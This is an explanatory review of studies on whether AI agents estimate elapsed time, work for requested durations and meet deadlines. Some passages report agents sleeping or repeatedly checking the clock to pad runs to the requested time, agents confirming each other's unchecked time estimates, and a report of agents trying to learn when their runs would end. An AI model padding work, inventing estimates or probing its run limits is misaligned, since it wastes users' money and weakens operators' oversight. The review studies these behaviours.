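Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that language models know longer text takes longer to write, and that reasoning models give priority to recorded times. This is narrower than their conclusion that models can perceive the passage of time, because a person could judge how long a conversation lasted from its transcript without ever having heard it.

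The researchers also examined whether models save time when users are in a hurry. When users said they were, the models' answers to three sets of questions were on average 5.5% to 10.6% shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this could simply be because "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings.

In a game called BombRush, a model had to reach a bomb before a countdown ended, and every token of its reasoning took time off the clock. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ wrote less as the time ran down, while Qwen2.5 72B, which was already concise, hardly changed. The prompt included the remaining time at every step, so the models didn't have to estimate it.

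### What agents say after a task

Garikaparthi also asked models how long they had spent on a task they had just finished, without giving them any timing information. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3's median estimate was nearly right, but its estimates did not correlate with the runtimes, so the near match was probably a coincidence.

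He then had GPT-5 and GPT-4o work as agents, with a shell and a text editor, on six longer jobs such as building a web page or a set of tests. He reports the ratio of estimated to actual runtime for each job, and the deviations below are calculated from those ratios.

| Agent | Deviation of forecasts | Deviation of estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 9 | About 7 |
| GPT-4o | About 3.6 | About 13 |

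GPT-4o's estimates were much worse after the work than before it, mainly because of four runs of just over ten minutes each. It estimated that one of these had taken 30 seconds. All four ended between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. With six jobs per model, these figures are rough, but doing the work clearly didn't give either agent a reliable idea of how long it took.

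### Taking the evidence away in stages

The agents in AgentTime did far better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent, "How long did it take you to complete this task?" Ten tasks came from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research results, and three came from TUA-Bench, which tests work in a terminal. The other ten came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Every agent answered twice at each of five levels of evidence.

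| Level | What the agent had |
|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of its finished session, its usual tools and a tool that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the session, with all tools switched off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, with no tools |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without time cues or encrypted reasoning |

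At the Oracle level, the agent only has to call the tool and repeat the answer, so this level checks whether it understands the question. At the Native level, it can still look for evidence, such as by running `date` or listing the files it created. At the Context-only level, it can use only what is already in the session.

At the Replay level, the researchers also removed the scaffold and sent the transcript, including the model's reasoning, straight to the model's API. If a copied session contained a time hint missing from the log, the estimates should get worse at this level. At the Scrubbed level, the researchers also deleted the time cues and the encrypted reasoning.

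With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They changed little from Native to Replay, so the agents didn't need their tools or scaffold to answer well. Removing the time cues changed the estimates much more. Sol's deviation rose from 1.07 to 5.38, while Astra's grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6.

Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from the science questions. The next table separates these from the other 13 tasks. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures if every task counts equally.

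| Agent | Scrubbed, all 23 tasks | Scrubbed, without science questions | Scrubbed, science questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.38 | 1.7 | About 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 2.6 | 1.4 | About 6 |
| Fable 5.1 | About 2.6 | 2.0 | About 4 |

Sol's 5.38 therefore averages moderate misses on agent work with very large ones on short questions. Rounding to whole minutes may account for part of this. These runs had no requested time, so the paper's introduction can't be right to attribute the misses to short questions that agents "padded to the requested time".

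Scrubbing may have made it especially hard to estimate how long the science questions took. When an agent answers one, it spends nearly all of its time reasoning. With the encrypted reasoning deleted, the transcript may contain little more than a question and an answer, which could have taken ten seconds or ten minutes. On these tasks, the Scrubbed level removes most of the evidence of how much work the agent did, as well as the evidence of time. A fairer test would remove the timestamps but keep the reasoning, or replace it with text of the same length.

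The agents also differed in how readily they guessed. Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers until the researchers asked again for a best estimate, and Fable gave none in 8. Sol always gave a number, and its errors were the largest. An agent that admits it can't tell is more helpful to a user than one that makes up a figure.

### A sense of time, or timestamps and length?

Agents that accurately estimate how long a task took once it is finished could have some sense of time passing, or they could be reading the timestamps in the transcript and, where there are none, judging by the transcript's length.

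The results across the five levels fit the second explanation well. Sol was off by about 7% with the time cues in view, and its error was many times larger without them. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues changed the timestamps but kept the replies the same, the reasoning models' answers changed.

On the 13 agent tasks, however, the agents' estimates were off by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.0 without time cues. The length of the transcript could explain this accuracy. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each scaffold, the researchers compared runtimes with the number of transcript events, such as messages and tool calls, and with the agents' own estimates. They measured correlation on a logarithmic scale, with 1 meaning that two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 meaning that they are unrelated.

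| Scaffold | Number of events and runtime | Agent's estimate and runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Codex | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In both scaffolds, the number of events correlated slightly better with the runtime than the agent's own estimate did. A correlation shows only whether longer runs get longer estimates, so an agent whose estimates were always ten times too long would have a perfect correlation and a deviation of 10.

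The agents' estimates might still contain information that the event count leaves out. A post about the AgentTime project, published before the paper, reported that estimates kept a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after the researchers accounted for transcript length. The post presented this as a sign that agents track more than the number of tokens. The paper is more cautious and says that the correlations don't establish whether the estimates add anything.

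Even if confirmed, a correlation of 0.4 could arise without a sense of time. An agent can see that one event was a short file listing and another a large build, and it may have learned from training data that builds take longer. It could then give different estimates for two transcripts of 50 events each, based on what the events were.

Another, more basic reason to prefer the simpler explanation is that a delay can't affect the model's estimate if it leaves no trace in the context, as when servers are slow. The 13 tasks can't show which parts of the context agents rely on. If most of those runs took about the same time, a fixed guess might have been nearly as accurate as the agents' estimates.

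### Estimates that spread from one agent to another

When agents work together, one agent's estimate can become evidence for the others. The early post describes this in AI Village, a project in which agents from different companies, each operating a computer, have worked on shared tasks since April 2025.

Agents that had seen another agent's estimate gave estimates within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in what the post calls matched controls. In one case, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

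This finding is preliminary and isn't in the paper. The post doesn't explain how the researchers matched the controls, which matters because agents on the same job may see the same evidence and reach similar estimates independently. The error in the example was also fairly harmless, since 80 minutes is only about 8% too long.

A larger error could spread the same way. If one agent says that a ten-minute job took an hour and two others agree, a user reading their messages sees three matching estimates, although only one agent made an estimate and none checked a clock. The post also reports that AI Village agents judged durations very accurately when they had timestamps, so a scaffold that timestamps the messages between agents would let each agent check the estimate.

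## Can agents work for a set time or to a deadline?

A user who asks an agent to keep improving a program for an hour wants it to work the full hour, while a user who needs a report by three o'clock is happy to get it at two. In both cases, the agent has to compare the time it has used with the time it was given and adjust its work accordingly. This is harder than estimating afterward how long the work took.

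### Requests from one minute to 60 hours

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can work for a requested time by adding an instruction to each of AgentTime's 222 tasks. It begins "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a duration. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with each requested duration typically four times the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. This made 1,991 runs, excluding seven in which Fable 5.1 refused the task.

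The agents got the duration once, at the start, and could check a clock themselves. Nobody stopped them when the time was up or sent them back to work if they finished early. A hidden limit ended a run only when it reached twice the longest duration requested for that task. A timer outside the container recorded the runtimes.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time (within 5% of the request) | 63% | 39% | 4% |
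| Early | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Late | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Deviation (typical factor by which runtime misses the request) | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.86 |
| Within-task slope | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The 5% rule is strict for short requests. The window for a 75-second request is only 7.5 seconds wide, and a single model step can take that long. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, typically about 15%, and about three-quarters of the overruns came on a task's shortest request. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 64% of the longest.

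Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests, with a median runtime of 1.8 times the requested time. It stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, typically with about 70% of the time left.

### Asking for 16 times more time

The within-task slope shows how much an agent's runtime changes when a user asks for more time on the same task. If the slope is β, then

change in runtime = (change in request)^β.

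Each task's longest request was usually 16 times its shortest. An agent that followed the request perfectly would have a slope of 1 and work 16 times longer. With a slope of 0, the request would make no difference. The measured slopes give

Astra: 16^0.90 ≈ 12.1 times longer

Sol: 16^0.58 ≈ 5.0 times longer

Fable: 16^0.24 ≈ 1.9 times longer.

An agent like Fable might work for 3 minutes when asked for 75 seconds, and for 6 minutes when asked for 20 minutes. People show a similar pattern when they judge durations, overestimating short ones and underestimating long ones. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give a simpler explanation for Fable's pattern, which is that it mostly works for as long as the task needs, however long it was asked to work.

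The comparison has to stay within a task because the researchers requested longer times for harder tasks. An agent that ignored the requests would still spend longer on the harder tasks, so it would appear to follow them. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, Fable's slope was 0.59, more than twice the within-task figure.

Fable did adjust its runtime to the request on open-ended work, where there is always more to build or improve. Its slope was 0.77 on five benchmarks of this kind and 0.16 on the other 13. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. Its runtime rose with the request but never reached even half of it, so a good slope doesn't mean that an agent works for the time requested.

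### Swapping the scaffolds

Fable ran in Claude Code and the two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, ran in Codex, so the difference could have come from the scaffolds. But Sol and Astra also differed from each other, which suggests the models were responsible. To test this directly, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 questions and 16 agent tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. The table compares 98 runs in each combination of model and scaffold.

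| Model | Scaffold | On time | Deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The slope depends far more on the model than on the scaffold. Changing the model changes it by about 0.7 in either scaffold, while changing the scaffold changes it by about 0.15 for either model. Both models have somewhat higher slopes in Codex, which may be partly because Codex reports the duration of every command to the agent, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

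The scaffold seems to matter more for punctuality, since Astra was on time less than half as often in Claude Code. But the swapped runs reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. When the researchers sent 20 of Astra's Codex question runs through OpenRouter, 7 were on time, compared with 12 of the original runs. Some of the drop in Claude Code may come from the connection. The same check on 35 of Fable's runs moved its slope by only 0.06, so the slopes are a sounder basis for comparing scaffolds.

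### What did the agents do with the time?

An agent can't notice a deadline passing during a long stretch of reasoning, because no new text reaches the model. In one of the swapped runs, Fable had 75 seconds for a hard question and thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It wrote that it was checking to pace itself within the 75 seconds, and it answered 15 minutes into the run. It had started counting at its first clock reading and left out the previous ten minutes.

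On another question, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds. It had an answer after about 20 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

An agent that ends on time may have stopped doing useful work before then. The researchers read transcripts of on-time runs on agent tasks and counted an agent as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the time, or if a job it needed was running. Of Astra's 49 on-time runs, 11 met this rule and 24 re-checked earlier work. In the other 14, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 runs. Fable was still working in all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few to show much about how it usually behaves.

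The 14 sleeping runs make up 9% of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, which include quiz questions and runs that missed the request. Re-checking was much more common, at 47%, and may have been worthwhile in some cases.

Sleeping meets the time request literally and uses hardly any tokens, but the user gets a finished result late and may pay for an idle rented machine. An agent that has run out of useful work could instead return the result and say that it finished early.

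The same skill could help an agent work against its operator. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 report of agents trying to find out when their runs would end.

### Did more time produce better work?

Each agent got the same score on nearly two-thirds of tasks whether it was asked to work for the shortest time or the longest. With the longest time, scores rose on 23% to 25% of tasks and fell on about one in eight. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so some of these changes must be due to chance. If chance raises scores as often as it lowers them, the extra time helped on only about one task in ten.

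Astra is the best test of whether more time improves scores, because it used the extra time. It worked about 12 times longer and scored higher on 23% of tasks. Fable's scores are weaker evidence because it didn't use most of its time.

Many of the tasks also left little room for improvement. Astra averaged 96% on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and all three agents scored below 11% on AssistantBench, a test of web research. Extra time may not help with a question the agent can already answer or one that is beyond it, but it can matter a lot on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

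The experiment used one wording of the instruction, the highest reasoning setting and three agents from two companies. There was only one run per task and request, so a single task's result may be due to chance. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so there is little evidence about multi-day work.

### Negotiating against a clock

Agents in AgentTime are supposed to use up their time, whereas those in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) could beat the deadline by finishing early. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, and had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on a salary, a start date and other terms. If time ran out, there was no deal.

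Both agents were told the total time once. In one of the two conditions, each incoming message also started with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it.

The countdown mainly led agents to accept offers they would otherwise have turned down. For offers of equal value and the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. The offers weren't noticeably better, and the negotiations contained about the same number of words.

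The agents could negotiate well enough to reach a deal. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they agreed in 98% to 100% of cases. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents had about as many chances to agree but did so less often.

They could also have estimated the time for themselves. To imitate speech, the software charged each message at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. Their messages averaged 93 words, so five messages used up

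5 × 93 / 150 = 3.1 minutes, or 186 seconds.

With a 240-second limit, less than a minute would then be left, minus the time the model took to generate its replies.

In follow-up experiments, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with either a reminder of the total limit at every turn or an instruction to work out the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each row has its own baseline because results varied between batches of runs.

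| Model | Substitute | Limit given once | With the substitute | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeat the limit | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeat the limit | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeat the limit | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Track the time | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Track the time | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Track the time | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

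GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it was told to track the time itself than when it saw a countdown. Without the countdown, it had no clock whether or not it got this instruction, so a lack of information can't be the only reason it usually fails. Without the instruction, it apparently either didn't calculate the time or didn't act on the result. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini at all.

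In a separate test with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, telling the agent at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency led to more deals than the countdown did, even though this message contained no time. So the countdown may help partly by reminding the agent to hurry. But the urgent message is the same at every turn, so an agent can't use it to pace itself.

The countdown raised the closing rate for most models, but only 5 of 10 model configurations showed a statistically clear gain. Qwen3 8B without reasoning closed about 31% of deals with or without the countdown. With reasoning, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message, used up its time after a few turns and almost never reached a deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed fewer than 4% in every condition, which could reflect trouble with time or with the negotiation. The study has no human comparison, so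 it doesn't show whether people would do better after hearing the limit once.

### Problems with a time budget

A clock tool is less intrusive than a countdown, but the agent has to use it. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models such a tool for mathematics and science problems. They first measured how long a model took without a limit, then set time limits from 0.75 to 3 times that long. Late answers counted as wrong.

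The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time with the 0.75 budget. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder one. The last column gives the range across the three sets.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH | Answers with at least one timer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 43 | 75 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33 | 48 | 34 | 8–40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30 | 36 | 48 | 53–94% |
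| Qwen3 14B | 30 | 18 | 38 | 6–10% |
| TimelyLM 8B | 53 | 52 | 56 | 100% |

A model that ignored the budget would still finish on time whenever it worked a quarter faster than before. Qwen3 14B rarely checked the timer, so its scores give a rough idea of how often that happens. DeepSeek checked the timer on every problem but did hardly better than Qwen3 14B on AIME. It finished three-quarters of the easier MATH problems on time. Checking a clock seems to help only if the model can also cut its reasoning short. Similarly, the models that Su and colleagues tested could look up the date without changing their advice.

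TimelyLM is Qwen3 8B after training on this skill. Ma and colleagues first trained it on worked examples with time limits, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. A late answer earned nothing. A correct answer on time earned a reward plus a bonus for using the budget:

bonus ∝ sin(90° × time used / time allowed).

An answer given at half the allowed time gets 71% of the full bonus, and one given at 90% of it gets 99%. On AIME, the examples alone raised the share of answers given on time from 30% to 47%, and the reinforcement learning raised it to 53%. Accuracy rose less, from 27% to 33%, because some of the additional on-time answers were wrong.

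Training with the bonus could also encourage the padding seen in AgentTime, because a model that is already sure of its answer gets a higher reward by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents learn to follow duration instructions from reinforcement learning that includes them, but they haven't tested this.

Ma and colleagues also found that the best model for a deadline depends on how slow the tools are. Suppose a small model needs one second per step and a large one needs four. In two minutes, with instant tools, the small model can take 120 steps and the large one 30. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, both complete two steps, so the result depends on the quality of each step. In text adventure games with no tool delay, an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes beat versions with 14 and 32 billion. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best.

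### Where does a running countdown help?

A countdown makes the most difference when the time is tight but sufficient. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the negotiations without the simulated speaking time and shortened the time limits to keep the task difficult.

| Time limit | Deals, limit given once | Deals, with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |
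| 120 seconds or more | About 100% | About 100% |

Hardly any pair could finish in 15 seconds, and nearly all could finish in two minutes without a countdown. With 30 seconds, whether a pair finished depended on whether it had one.

The agent also needs a way to save time, such as accepting an offer, skipping an optional test or handing in a draft. It has to work in fairly short steps, because the scaffold can update a countdown only between them. A scaffold could add the remaining time to every tool result with little overhead, but this wouldn't have helped Fable during its ten minutes of uninterrupted thought. In a case like that, the operator would need to limit the length of each reasoning step.

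AgentTime did not test a running countdown. Astra did well by checking the clock on its own, so a countdown would probably add little for it. It is unclear whether one would help Fable, since Fable often seemed to stop because it considered the task finished.

### Remembering to act at a set time

Some jobs have to happen at a particular moment, such as sending an email at 11:50. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to remember an intention and carry it out later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses what to do next. It can also carry out tasks from a menu that includes decoys. The agent sees the time only if it asks.

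The week includes 26 time-based tasks. A day has only 10 to 13 steps, so an agent that doesn't check the clock at the right step can easily miss a task. Liu and Gabriel ran eight models, including GPT-5.4, with several kinds of help. Some setups sent periodic nudges to check for new information, but the nudges didn't include the time.

| Setup | Clock-dependent tasks done on time | Wrong actions of any kind, all eight models |
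|---|---|---|
| No help | 46% | 199 |
| Agent keeps a to-do list | 45% | 134 |
| Agent can switch nudges on | 55% | 178 |
| Nudge every 60 simulated minutes | 55% | 422 |
| Nudge every 30 simulated minutes | 60% | 489 |
| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 60% | 273 |
| Majority vote of the helpers | 68% | 655 |

More frequent nudges led agents to complete more tasks on time, but also to take many more actions that weren't due. The to-do list reduced mistakes but didn't improve punctuality. It can remind an agent that an email is due at 11:50, but it doesn't show the current time.

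Agents scored best on average when they controlled the nudges themselves, with 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary actions. The paper's tables show that this is the average of the eight models and that GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, although the abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score. All the models went through the same simulated week, so a different week might produce a different ranking.

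*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give useful reminders that nobody asked for. For example, a user mentions that something in the oven needs 45 minutes, chats about other things, and later makes a remark that shows the time is up. A helpful assistant would then bring up the oven. The benchmark has 143 scenarios about times and deadlines. The model has no clock to check, so it has to rely on the conversation. The table gives GPT-4.1's success rate in these scenarios.

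| Conversation | No reminder requested | Reminder requested |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 58.7% | 81.1% |
| Short, with another request in the last message | 35.0% | 51.0% |
| 40,000 tokens | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| 40,000 tokens, with another request in the last message | 15.4% | 32.9% |

An explicit request for a reminder helps in every case, but a long conversation or a competing request still causes many failures. A model may still have the information when it fails. Across the benchmark's everyday scenarios, GPT-4o didn't bring up the earlier facts, although it could answer direct questions about them at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens.

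None of the scenarios about time include a case where a reminder would be wrong, so a model that always gives reminders would do well on them. In other parts of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning gave 98% of the needed reminders when there was no competing request, but correctly stayed silent in only 44% of cases where the risk had already passed.

Ordinary software can keep track of tasks that have a fixed time. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) proposes a store in which each intention has a condition, an action and a status. Fixed rules check the time conditions against the clock, and a language model judges only the conditions that depend on events. The schedulers in Claude Code and OpenClaw also use ordinary software to track the time and start a turn at a chosen time.

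The model still has to enter the right time and keep it up to date. In one PM-Bench run, a task had moved to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. Qwen3 32B checked the clock and gave the medicine but didn't do the task. A rule would have prevented this only if the model had recorded the new time when the task moved.
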